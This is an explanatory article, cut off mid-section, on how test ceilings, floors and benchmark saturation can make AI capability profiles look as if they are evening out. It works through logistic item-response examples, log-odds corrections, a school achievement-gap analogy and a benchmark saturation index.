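# How benchmark ceilings and benchmark replacement distort measured convergence in AI capabilities

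## Capability profiles and the claim that they are evening out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some kinds of work far better than others. A system may solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and then misread a clock face. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether this unevenness is shrinking as the systems improve, and much of their evidence consists of test scores. Once the best systems come close to full marks on a test, it can no longer measure their progress, and researchers write a harder one to replace it. Reaching a test's ceiling and replacing the test can each change how uneven the scores look, even when the underlying abilities have not moved closer together.

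### What a capability profile is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, usually by the percentage of items each system gets right. People seldom care about the items themselves, but take the benchmark to represent a wider area of ability, or domain, such as mathematics, programming or solving visual puzzles.

A capability profile is a system's levels of ability in several domains at one date. Nobody can observe those levels directly, so analysts pick at least one benchmark for each domain and compare the scores. The benchmarks they use at a given date form the benchmark portfolio. The spread of a profile is how far apart its levels are. Analysts compute the measured spread from scores, while the underlying spread is the distance between the abilities themselves. Convergence is a fall in the spread across domains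 over time.

An invented system, tested in two successive years, shows what a claim of convergence looks like.

| Domain | Score in year 1 | Score in year 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| Programming | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Chart reading | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Visual puzzles | 20% | 55% | 35 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from 50 points to 35. The standard deviation, which reflects how far all four scores lie from their average, falls from 19.2 points to 13.7. Both measures of spread drop by roughly 30%. Whether the spread in the underlying capabilities has also dropped depends on whether rising from 70% to 90% in mathematics took less progress than rising from 20% to 55% in visual puzzles, which the percentages alone don't show.

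How even a system's capabilities look also depends on which domains are measured. A system could look fairly even across school subjects but very uneven across occupations. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes three ways to choose domains: by cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as writing and coding, or by the tasks people use the models for. A short list of domains can hide peaks and dips, but a long one becomes unmanageable. The European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills, for example, has about 14,000 entries.

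Journalists also write of convergence when rival systems reach similar scores. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, for instance, reports a finding by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that leading models have become "nearly indistinguishable" in performance. That is a fall in the spread between systems, but only the spread across domains within a system bears on whether capability profiles are evening out. Competition can reduce the first without changing the second. For example, two competing systems that both score 90% in mathematics and 40% in visual puzzles have identical scores, yet each has a 50-point gap between the two domains.

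### Jaggedness and the human yardstick

An uneven capability profile is commonly called "jagged", a term that comes from a field experiment by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, and his co-authors. They gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 knowledge workers at the Boston Consulting Group. Help from an AI model raised performance on some tasks and lowered it on others that seemed about as difficult. They called the boundary between the two the "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, popularized the related phrase "jagged intelligence". The observation is older than these terms. As Morris and colleagues recall, Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation compared with basic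 perception.

The word's meaning has drifted since the experiment. Mollick and his co-authors measured what people achieved with a model's help, but later writers mostly apply the word to the model's own results. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other uses, including larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and accuracy declining as a model spends more steps on a problem. These irregularities are real, but a capability profile shows only unevenness across tasks or domains.

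Scores on different tests share no unit, and 60% may be brilliant on one exam and poor on another. Comparing domains therefore requires a common yardstick, and most writers use human performance. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" because a model seems jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. They propose the average of a group of people as the baseline, since humans are uneven too, and the group can be either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. A model with the same peaks and valleys as that group counts as smooth. Their jaggedness index, a single number for a model's unevenness, starts from scores expressed relative to human performance.

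Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% right against 90.1% for humans. The 50.1% would be hard to interpret without the human score. The Olympiad result belongs to one system and the clock-reading result to whichever model scored highest, so together they describe the best performance across the field, which can be stronger in every domain than any single system.

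Human ability is itself uneven, so its use as a baseline is open to objection. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, discusses drawings by the data scientist Colin Fraser that show human ability as a spiky star. People have strong social intuition but poor working memory, and they are slow at arithmetic. The essay adds that humans would look jagged to a bat because they walk into walls in the dark. The choice of baseline therefore affects any trend. A model could match average adults in every domain while the gaps between it and experts still varied widely from domain to domain.

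### Who expects the unevenness to fade

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET distinguishes several ways the frontier of AI capabilities could change. AI could improve most where it is already strong, improve evenly across tasks, or catch up where it is weak. Toner finds that many people expect it to catch up. Some look forward to "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does, so that firms would not need to reorganise around a tool with odd gaps. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses.

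Her clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its vertical axis runs from GPT-2 as a preschooler through GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler to an automated AI researcher. A single scale cannot show a capability profile. Using one assumes that abilities rise together, so the chart cannot count as evidence that they do.

The argument from automated research at least supplies a mechanism by which capabilities could even out, and Morris and colleagues grant it some weight. They allow that jaggedness may be "merely an artifact of a particular moment in time", since a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning to remove its relative weaknesses. The system would have to be good at research on its weak domains, which people who expect lasting jaggedness doubt.

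A drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo often appears in the same discussion, although it supports a different claim. Mollick describes it in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He reports Pueyo's view that the growing frontier will outpace the jaggedness, so that AI may stay relatively bad at some things and still become better at them than any human. Suppose that human ability is 5 on some scale in each of two domains, and that a system moves from 8 and 3 to 12 and 7. The system now exceeds human ability in both domains, but the gap between its scores is still 5. The Algorithmic Bridge reads the drawing more strongly, taking it to mean that the gaps are a symptom of immaturity and will fill in with more computation and data. That would be convergence, whereas a system can overtake humans everywhere without its capabilities evening out.

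Some writers claim that the narrowing has already begun. In the newsletter post *The jagged frontier was a measurement error*, Nate argues that the jagged picture only ever described the results of asking for one answer in one attempt, with no organisational structure, and not AI intelligence itself. He says the frontier was smoothed by a way of working that four organisations reached independently: break the problem up, work on the parts in parallel, check the results and repeat. His main evidence is a harness that the company Cursor built for programming. A harness is software that steers a model through many steps. Cursor's ran for four days without human guidance, solved a research-grade problem in spectral graph theory and improved on the human solution.

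Nate stresses that a tool for programming succeeded in mathematics. The transfer is notable, but a computer can often check a program, and a mathematical proof can also be checked strictly, so the case shows strong domains getting stronger. Evidence of smoothing would have to come from a weak domain. Nate also shifts from the model alone to the system formed by the model and its harness. Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness of a model on its own from that of a system with tools and an interface. The system's jaggedness could shrink while the model's stayed the same.

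Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that models have improved quickly in some of their weak spots. SimpleBench is a set of common-sense questions, such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 scored about half that, and the first models reached human level roughly a year and a half later. Scores on tests of computer use about doubled in six months. Consistency, however, has hardly changed. With colleagues at Princeton, Kirgis measured whether models give the same result, take the same path and use the same resources when they repeat a task, and found little improvement even though accuracy rose a great deal. He also describes a model that connected itself to an online whiteboard to play tic-tac-toe but lost the game. He does not calculate the spread across capabilities, and he warns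 that developers can tune models to such benchmarks in ways that do not generalise. His post supports the claim that particular weak spots are improving, which is weaker than the claim that the whole profile is evening out.

Morris and colleagues come closest to a claim based on measurement. They compare two successive Gemini models on one mathematics test and one test of visual puzzles, and conclude that Gemini's capabilities "are becoming smoother" because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics did. They offer the comparison as a worked example of their method. Two tests are weak evidence of a trend, and their overall conclusion is that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged".

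### Who expects it to last

Toner makes the same argument at greater length. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. She attributes the fast progress in mathematics and code to their clean reward signals. By contrast, it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Arranging a summer of camps for several children, taking into account their friends' plans and the camps' reviews, is also hard to turn into a reward, though it takes no great intellect.

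A model also needs the context of a task in a form it can process. A code base is text that a user can paste into the model's input. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages finances at Georgetown through awkward web portals, with partly outdated guidance, and who has to know whom to call for an exception. Some systems also have opponents who try to make them fail, such as a service on the open web or a military system, while a scientist's AI assistant has none. Finally, AI is less capable at physical work than at cognitive work, and the border between them is blurred. An event planner can do much of the job from a screen but does it worse without visiting the venue.

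Toner's points about context and hostile settings are more about where people use models than about what models can do under test conditions. A profile computed from benchmarks could therefore flatten while the systems' usefulness still varied widely between workplaces. Her point about reward signals also applies to benchmarks, because a task with a clear right answer is easy both to train on and to test. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, which it attributes to reasoning models. That fits Toner's account, but metrics of this kind can't measure progress on work that nobody knows how to score. Much of the disagreement is about whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to other work, which remains an open question.

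Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that one obstacle to evening out capabilities is that language models do not learn permanently from new tasks. He cites an attempt by a group of scientists to map AI ability, in which mathematics, reading and reasoning improved rapidly and memory very little. But when one weakness holds back a whole product, he writes, companies concentrate on it and it can disappear suddenly, as happened when better image generation let AI produce good presentation slides. Such fixes even out a profile one weakness at a time. Mollick still expects jaggedness to persist, because every sudden advance so far has left other areas where people are needed.

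In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives the expectation a mathematical form. He pictures tasks as a river and a model's knowledge as pylons under a bridge. The model has to interpolate between pylons, and it is less reliable on longer spans. If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, doubling the density of pylons shortens them to 1 and 4 metres. Every span becomes safer, but a walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones. Gans concludes that scaling improves reliability and leaves relative jaggedness unchanged. However, the difference between long and short spans has halved, from 6 metres to 3, so capabilities appear to converge if spread is measured as a difference but not if it is measured as a ratio. The ratio stays constant only if pylons are added in proportion everywhere. A company that added them only in the longest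 gaps, as Mollick's account of bottlenecks suggests companies do, would change it.

Others expect the unevenness to grow. In Fraser's drawings, as The Algorithmic Bridge explains them, the spikes lengthen with scale and the valleys between them stay deep. BCG, the consulting firm where Mollick's experiment took place, advises chief executives to plan for a scenario in which the frontier becomes more pronounced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes present capabilities as jagged and treats it as uncertain whether current shortcomings will be resolved by 2030.

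Lists of failures cannot show whether capability profiles are evening out, because they go out of date. Toner opened with 2024 models that could not count how many times two lines cross, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives the sensible rule that researchers should retest any finding of inability on each new model. Measuring a trend in the spread of capabilities requires results for the same domains on at least two dates.

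### Three causes of a narrower profile

Even with such results, the invented profile above could have narrowed for different reasons. The weak domains may have caught up. In that case, the system's ability at visual puzzles grew faster than its ability in mathematics, perhaps because developers worked on visual puzzles, and the underlying spread fell along with the measured one.

The strong domains may instead have slowed, perhaps because useful training material for mathematics ran short or research effort moved elsewhere. The underlying spread would still fall, but this would be worse news for anyone who depends on the weak domains, since performance on visual puzzles may have improved no faster than before.

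Or the mathematics test may have stopped registering progress. If the answer key is wrong on one item in ten, a system that answers every item correctly scores 90%. The system's mathematical ability could have kept pace with its ability at visual puzzles, or pulled further ahead, and the table would still show 90%. The measured spread would fall even though the underlying spread had held steady or grown.

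These causes can also operate together, and the data in the table are not enough to distinguish them. Giving both the year-1 and year-2 systems a harder mathematics test would help. The gain would be small if progress in mathematics had slowed, and large if the old test's ceiling had limited the measured gain.

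## How a test's ceiling shrinks a gap that has not changed

A test can make a capability profile look more even while it still registers progress. Scores become less sensitive to ability as they approach the maximum, and the strongest domain approaches it first. To calculate how much this narrows the measured gap, analysts need a rule that converts ability into a score.

### From ability to score

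The usual rule comes from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to explain answers by two quantities: the ability of the person taking the test and the difficulty of the item. Nobody observes either quantity directly. The theory places both on one scale and estimates them from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets out for use with language models, only the difference between the two matters:

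chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The chance rises to 73.1% if its ability is 1 unit higher and to 95.3% if it is 3 units higher. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by e, about 2.718. If all items on a test are equally difficult, the chance of success on one item is also the expected score on the whole test.

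The score follows an S-shaped logistic curve as ability rises, steep in the middle and flattening toward both ends. Raising ability from 0 to 1 unit above the difficulty adds 23 points to the score, while raising it from 3 to 4 units above adds only 3.

The S-shaped curve is a modelling assumption that AI systems need not follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) chose it for whole benchmarks on practical grounds in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and that the transitions between these conditions are smooth. Other curves also fit these assumptions.

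### A constant gap that seems to close

Suppose a system's ability is 1 in mathematics and −1 in visual puzzles, measured on a common scale, which might be based on human performance. The test in each domain has a difficulty of 0. Each year the system gains 2 units in both domains, so its abilities stay 2 units apart.

| Year | Ability in mathematics | Ability in visual puzzles | Mathematics score | Visual puzzles score | Measured gap in points |
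|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4.1 |

The measured gap, calculated from unrounded scores, falls by 91% in two years. Between years 2 and 3, the same gain of 2 units adds 4.1 points to the mathematics score and 22.2 points to the score on visual puzzles. A plot of the scores would show the weak domain catching up, although the real gap had not changed.

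Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats a benchmark as unable to separate models once scores exceed 90%. On the logistic curve, a benchmark loses this power gradually. At a score of 50%, a small improvement in ability raises the score at a rate of 25 points per unit of ability, compared with 9 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. Krakauer measures a benchmark's power to separate models by the standard deviation of scores among models released at around the same time. The standard deviation would also fall if rival developers' models had become equally good, so a low value alone cannot prove that the test is the cause.

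### When the underlying gap grows

The ceiling can also hide a widening gap. If mathematics improves by 3 units a year while visual puzzles still improve by 2, ability in mathematics is 1, 4 and 7 in years 1 to 3, and ability in visual puzzles is −1, 1 and 3. The underlying gap therefore doubles from 2 units to 4. The table below compares this case with the constant gap and with a third case, in which mathematics improves by only 1.5 units a year and the underlying gap halves. Ability in visual puzzles is the same in all three.

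| Year | Underlying gap halves | Underlying gap stays the same | Underlying gap doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 units, 46.2 points | 2 units, 46.2 points | 2 units, 46.2 points |
| 2 | 1.5 units, 19.3 points | 2 units, 22.2 points | 3 units, 25.1 points |
| 3 | 1 unit, 2.9 points | 2 units, 4.1 points | 4 units, 4.7 points |

By year 3 the measured gaps in the three cases differ by less than 2 points. On a 100-item test, a score near 95% has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 2 points. All three cases would therefore look like strong convergence, and you couldn't tell from the scores which one had happened.

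The measured gap can never exceed the distance between the weaker score and 100%, whatever curve connects ability to scores. Once visual puzzles reach 95.3%, the mathematics score can be at most 4.7 points higher, and raising the system's mathematical ability from 7 units to 70 would add less than a tenth of a point to the gap. A measured gap that starts at 46.2 points must shrink once the weaker score passes 53.8%.

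### Rising off the floor looks like divergence

The bottom of the scale also shrinks measured gaps, so a constant gap appears to widen as scores rise from there. Suppose that the system with the constant gap had first been tested two years earlier, when its abilities were −3 and −5. It would have scored 4.7% in mathematics and 0.7% in visual puzzles. Over the full five years, the measured gap would have been 4.1, 22.2, 46.2, 22.2 and 4.1 points. The first three years alone would suggest that the system was becoming more uneven, and the last three that it was evening out, although the underlying gap was 2 units throughout.

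The general result follows from subtracting one logistic curve from another. Call the underlying gap g, and let m be the distance from the test's difficulty to the midpoint between the two abilities. Then

measured gap = sinh(g/2) / (cosh(m) + cosh(g/2))

where sinh(x) is half of e^x − e^−x and cosh(x) is half of e^x + e^−x. The only term that changes as the system improves is cosh(m). It is smallest, at 1, when m is 0, and it grows in both directions. The measured gap is therefore hump-shaped. It peaks when the two abilities lie equally far above and below the difficulty, and its value there simplifies to tanh(g/4), where tanh is sinh divided by cosh. For a gap of 2 units, tanh(0.5) gives the 46.2 points in the tables. A gap of 1 unit peaks at 24.5 points and a gap of 4 units at 76.2. A measured gap of about 25 points could thus come from a 1-unit gap in the middle of a test or from a 3-unit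 gap near its top, as in year 2 of the doubling case.

The formula gives a rough check for a pair of published scores if the two tests are alike. A small, equal gain in ability in both domains widens the measured gap if the scores add up to less than 100%, and narrows it if they add up to more.

Floor effects are common because developers often make new tests too hard for existing models. For example, Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. At the ceiling, they expect OpenAI's o1 and o3 to both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the same idea in an economic model of how benchmarks become less informative. In the model, an item distinguishes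 best between systems when its difficulty is close to the capability of the leading ones, and poorly when it is much easier or harder. They assume this pattern, whereas in item response theory it follows from the logistic curve.

### What log-odds can and cannot recover

If the logistic curve is right, analysts can undo its effect by converting each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A system that scores 95.3% has about 20 successes for every failure, and the logarithm of 20 is about 3, which is how far the system's ability lies above the difficulty. In log-odds, the constant gap stays at 2 and the widening gap grows from 2 to 3 to 4.

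Even when one test is harder than the other, the correction still gives the right trend in the gap, though not the right size, as long as neither test changes. If the visual puzzles test had a difficulty of 1 instead of 0, the log-odds gap would be 3 units in every year instead of 2.

Measuring the gap in log-odds changes the reading of the invented profile from the previous section. There the mathematics score rose from 70% to 90% and the visual puzzles score from 20% to 55%, so the gap fell from 50 points to 35, a drop of 30%. In log-odds, mathematics gained 1.35 units and visual puzzles 1.59, so the gap fell from 2.23 units to 2.00, a drop of only 11%. If the two domains had gained equally and reached the same average log-odds, the gap would still have fallen to about 39 points. On this model, then, about 11 of the 15 points came from the shape of the curve and only 4 from visual puzzles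 catching up.

The method breaks down near 100%. A perfect score has no failures, so its log-odds are undefined. The log-odds of a nearly perfect score are defined but very noisy. The standard error of log-odds is roughly the square root of (1/number right + 1/number wrong). A system that gets 49 of 50 items right has log-odds of 3.89 with a standard error of 1.01, while one that gets 25 right has log-odds of 0 with a standard error of 0.28. Missing one more item would have lowered the first system's log-odds to 3.18.

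The measured gap between two scores includes the noise in both. If a system gets 49 of 50 items right in mathematics and 45 of 50 in visual puzzles, the log-odds gap is 1.7 units with a standard error of 1.1. The data are therefore about as consistent with equal abilities as with a gap of 3.4 units.

Test designers describe the same problem in terms of information. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a test information function, which shows how precisely a benchmark estimates ability at each point on the scale. An item provides more information when its difficulty matches the system's ability and when it sharply separates strong systems from weak ones. Under the simple logistic model, an item provides about 14 times as much information about a system at its difficulty as about one 4 units above it. A test would therefore need about 14 times as many such items to measure the stronger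 system as precisely.

Some analysts avoid the undefined log-odds of a perfect score by adding half a success and half a failure to every count. A perfect score then has log-odds of 4.6 on a 50-item test and 6.9 on a 500-item test, a difference that reflects only the lengths of the tests. A system that answers every item correctly could be just above the difficulty of the hardest items or far beyond it, and no transformation of its score can show which.

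Many tests also have a maximum below 100%, because some items are faulty, and a minimum above 0%, because systems can guess. Random guessing on questions with four options scores about 25%, as Ho and colleagues note. Analysts can allow for both limits by taking the logarithm of (score − floor) / (ceiling − score), but they have to know the ceiling. Krakauer used the best scores over time to estimate a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science. With a floor of 25%, a system that scores 90% is 1.9 units above the test's difficulty if the ceiling is 100%, and 3.5 units above it if the ceiling is 92%. Krakauer's estimate rests on eight data points, so uncertainty about the ceiling alone could shift a system's position by nearly as much as the 2-unit gap in the examples.

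### The same effect in school statistics

Education researchers met this problem when they tried to tell whether achievement gaps between groups of pupils were closing. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act led states to report the percentage of pupils in each group who reached a pass mark called "proficient". Schools with too few proficient pupils faced sanctions, so the difference between two groups' percentages became a common measure of inequality. Andrew Ho (2008), in *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, argued that such percentages give a limited and often misleading picture of gaps and their trends, because the result depends on where the pass mark sits. (He is a specialist in educational measurement, and a different person from the Anson Ho of the *Rosetta Stone* paper.)

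NAEP's *Comparing Achievement Gaps* (2008) illustrates this with real data and a thought experiment that it credits to the statistician Paul Holland. NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, is the main national test of American schoolchildren. On its 2003 mathematics test, which is scored from 0 to 500, fourth-graders who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches and those who did not differed by about 10 points near the middle of each group. The table gives the gap in the percentage of pupils reaching each of the test's three standards (basic, proficient and advanced), first as measured and then as it would be if every pupil gained 20 points.

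| Standard | Gap in 2003 (percentage points) | Gap after every pupil gains 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | 5 |
| Proficient | 13 | 13 |
| Advanced | 2 | 8 |

The same uniform gain makes the gap appear to close, stay the same or quadruple, depending on the standard. Most pupils in both groups would now reach the basic mark, so both percentages would approach 100 and the gap between them would shrink. Few pupils in either group had reached the advanced mark before, and the percentage reaching it would rise faster in the better-off group, so the gap there would widen. NAEP points out that the gap in mathematical skill would be just as large as before, and that it would be wrong to conclude from the advanced figures that teachers had neglected the strongest pupils in the poorer group.

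Researchers can correct for this by using the normal curve to convert each percentage into standard deviations, much as log-odds use the logistic curve. The correction is exact only if both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Researchers can check this for NAEP, which reports results on a scale, but states often published only the percentage of pupils at each level. People who compare AI systems across domains usually have only percentages too. They also compare scores from separate tests, such as those for mathematics and visual puzzles, and the same gain in ability may change those scores by different amounts. The school comparison avoids this problem because both groups of pupils sit the same test.

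### What happens when the tests differ

The examples so far have assumed that scores on both tests rise equally steeply with ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* calls this a simplification that may not hold in complex tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains the standard alternative, a two-parameter model that estimates the slope of the curve from the data, whereas the simplest model fixes it at 1. The score then depends on slope × (ability − difficulty). In the version that Ho and colleagues fit to whole benchmarks, the slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, so a benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty has a steeper curve than one that mixes easy and hard tasks.

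Slopes do seem to differ between benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Epoch AI's method assigns benchmarks released from 2024 onwards slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. The ratio is about 2 without regularization, a penalty that holds the estimates down. The author calls the comparison ad hoc, and some of the difference could come from old benchmarks whose scores sit near their ceilings. Still, 1.5 is a reasonable value to try, so the table returns to the system whose abilities stay 2 units apart and gives one of its two tests a slope of 1.5.

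| Measure | Steeper test | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | Neither | 46.2 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| Gap in points | Mathematics | 54.9 | 25.8 | 4.7 |
| Gap in points | Visual puzzles | 54.9 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Gap in log-odds | Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gap in log-odds | Mathematics | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Gap in log-odds | Visual puzzles | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The ceiling still shrinks the gap in points in every case, but the log-odds correction fails when the tests have different slopes. If the mathematics test is steeper, the log-odds gap grows by 80% even though the gap in ability has not changed. If the visual puzzles test is steeper, the log-odds gap shrinks by 80%. An analyst who converts percentages to log-odds without checking the slopes could therefore replace one false trend with another. Estimating the slopes requires many systems and many tests, so researchers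 fit these curves to whole collections of benchmarks at once.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line that stops abruptly at 0% and 100%. The two predicted held-out scores about equally well, with the straight line explaining 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%. If the straight line passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty and is as steep there as the logistic curve, the false convergence is just as strong, because the constant 2-unit gap would produce measured gaps of 50, 25 and, by year 3, 0 points.

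The two curves differ much more in how much progress they imply for a given gain in score. On the straight line, a rise from 55% to 65% takes as much progress as one from 85% to 95%. On the logistic curve, the second rise takes almost three times as much. So if a strong domain and a weak domain both gain 10 points, whether the strong one has progressed more depends on which curve is used, and the available scores provide little evidence for choosing between them.

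Krakauer's curve-fitting leaves the question just as open. He fitted three curves to the best score over time on each of five benchmarks: a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (an asymmetric S-curve) and a straight line. He compared them using a statistic that favours close fits and fewer parameters. The logistic curve did best on two benchmarks, the straight line on two and the Gompertz curve on one, often by tiny margins and with only seven to ten data points each. Because he plotted scores against dates, the shape of each curve also depends on both how the test's scores respond to ability and how fast the models improved. Scores on a test with a logistic response could still follow a straight line if ability grew faster as scores neared the ceiling.

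An analyst can drop the assumption of a common curve, but the Effective Altruism Forum essay explains that the data then determine only the order of abilities, and any rescaling that keeps the order fits equally well. The scores could show that a system had improved in both mathematics and visual puzzles, but not whether the gap between the two had changed.

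## Whether a saturated test means a solved task

A ceiling can hide progress only if there is progress left to make. A system that has mastered everything a test covers should score near 100%. If a weaker domain then catches up, the capability profile has become more even, and the narrowing is not just an effect of the test. A definition of saturation should therefore leave open whether the task is solved.

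### What counts as saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The gaps between the top systems' scores must be no larger than chance could produce, and those scores must lie near the test's observed ceiling, the highest level that systems have reached.

A test that meets only the first condition has stagnated. Suppose the five best systems all score between 60% and 61% on a test of 1,000 questions. The scores are too close to rank the systems, but nothing suggests that 61% is the highest achievable score. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such tests have become informative again after models began to work differently, for example by reasoning at length or using tools. Stagnation in a strong domain may also mean that the systems have stopped improving, in which case a narrowing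 profile would be real.

Systems can reach human level on a test without saturating it. If people average 75% and the five best systems score 78%, 82%, 86%, 90% and 94%, all five beat the human average, but a long test can still rank them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because reliable human baselines are often missing.

### Measuring it

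They turn the first condition into an index between 0 and 1, using the scores of the best and fifth-best systems:

index = e^−(R²), where R = (best score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

One of their examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 leads with 99.2%, and the fifth system has 98.2%.

1. The difference between the two scores is 1.0 point.
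2. The number of items, 500, is replaced by its square root, about 22.4.
3. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4] = 0.0338, or about 3.4 points.
4. R is 1.0 / 3.38, or 0.30.
5. The index is e^−(0.30²), or 0.92.

The index approaches 1 when the differences between the top systems' scores are much smaller than the uncertainty in those scores. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 "high" and one of at least 0.9 "very high".

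Akhtar and colleagues used the square root in step 2 because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost automatically. With all 500 items in the formula, the standard error for MATH-500 falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as "low". The usual 95% criterion would still class the five systems as alike, since the 1.0-point difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with full test sizes, the ranking of the tests hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for counting how many are saturated.

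| Test | Items | Best score minus fifth (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed questions) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 |

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its top systems score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. The index cannot distinguish stagnation from scores near the ceiling, because it measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. Its formula uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the leading system always counts as being at the ceiling. Determining whether a test is saturated in the full sense requires looking at the scores as well as the index.

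### How common it is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They started from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added others to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. Twenty-nine benchmarks had a high index, and 14 of those had a very high one. An analyst who picked four of the 60 at random to represent four domains would have about a 94% chance of including at least one with a high index.

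Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be among them. The proportion rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age became one of the two most consistent predictors only in a regression that also included test size, popularity, format and other properties. The other was test size. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added and so lowers the index.

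The study compared benchmarks of different ages at one time rather than following each one as it aged. Its results are compatible with the explanation Akhtar and colleagues favour, that developers gradually optimise for a fixed benchmark, but do not establish it. Older benchmarks also had more documented faults, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data. Akhtar and colleagues could not tell whether these faults caused the high indices or whether researchers had just had longer to find them.

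Their most quotable result, that keeping test questions private gave no protection, rests on only 4 private benchmarks out of 60, so the comparison could have missed a large difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying proportion would run from about 7% to 93%. The data provide no evidence that secrecy helps, but there are too few private benchmarks to show that it doesn't.

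Leaderboards are an imperfect source for these figures. Some omit new models, and leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or scoring rules. Five systems with similar scores on an outdated leaderboard might all trail a newer system it omits, in which case the test could still be informative.

### One test, three models

Whether a test is saturated depends on which systems take it. Shah (2026) demonstrated this in *SimGuide* with SimBench, a set of 47 planning tasks in which an AI agent acts for one of nine invented users. Each user has preferences for several parts of life, such as work and family. These preferences can conflict, and the right plan depends on which ones apply.

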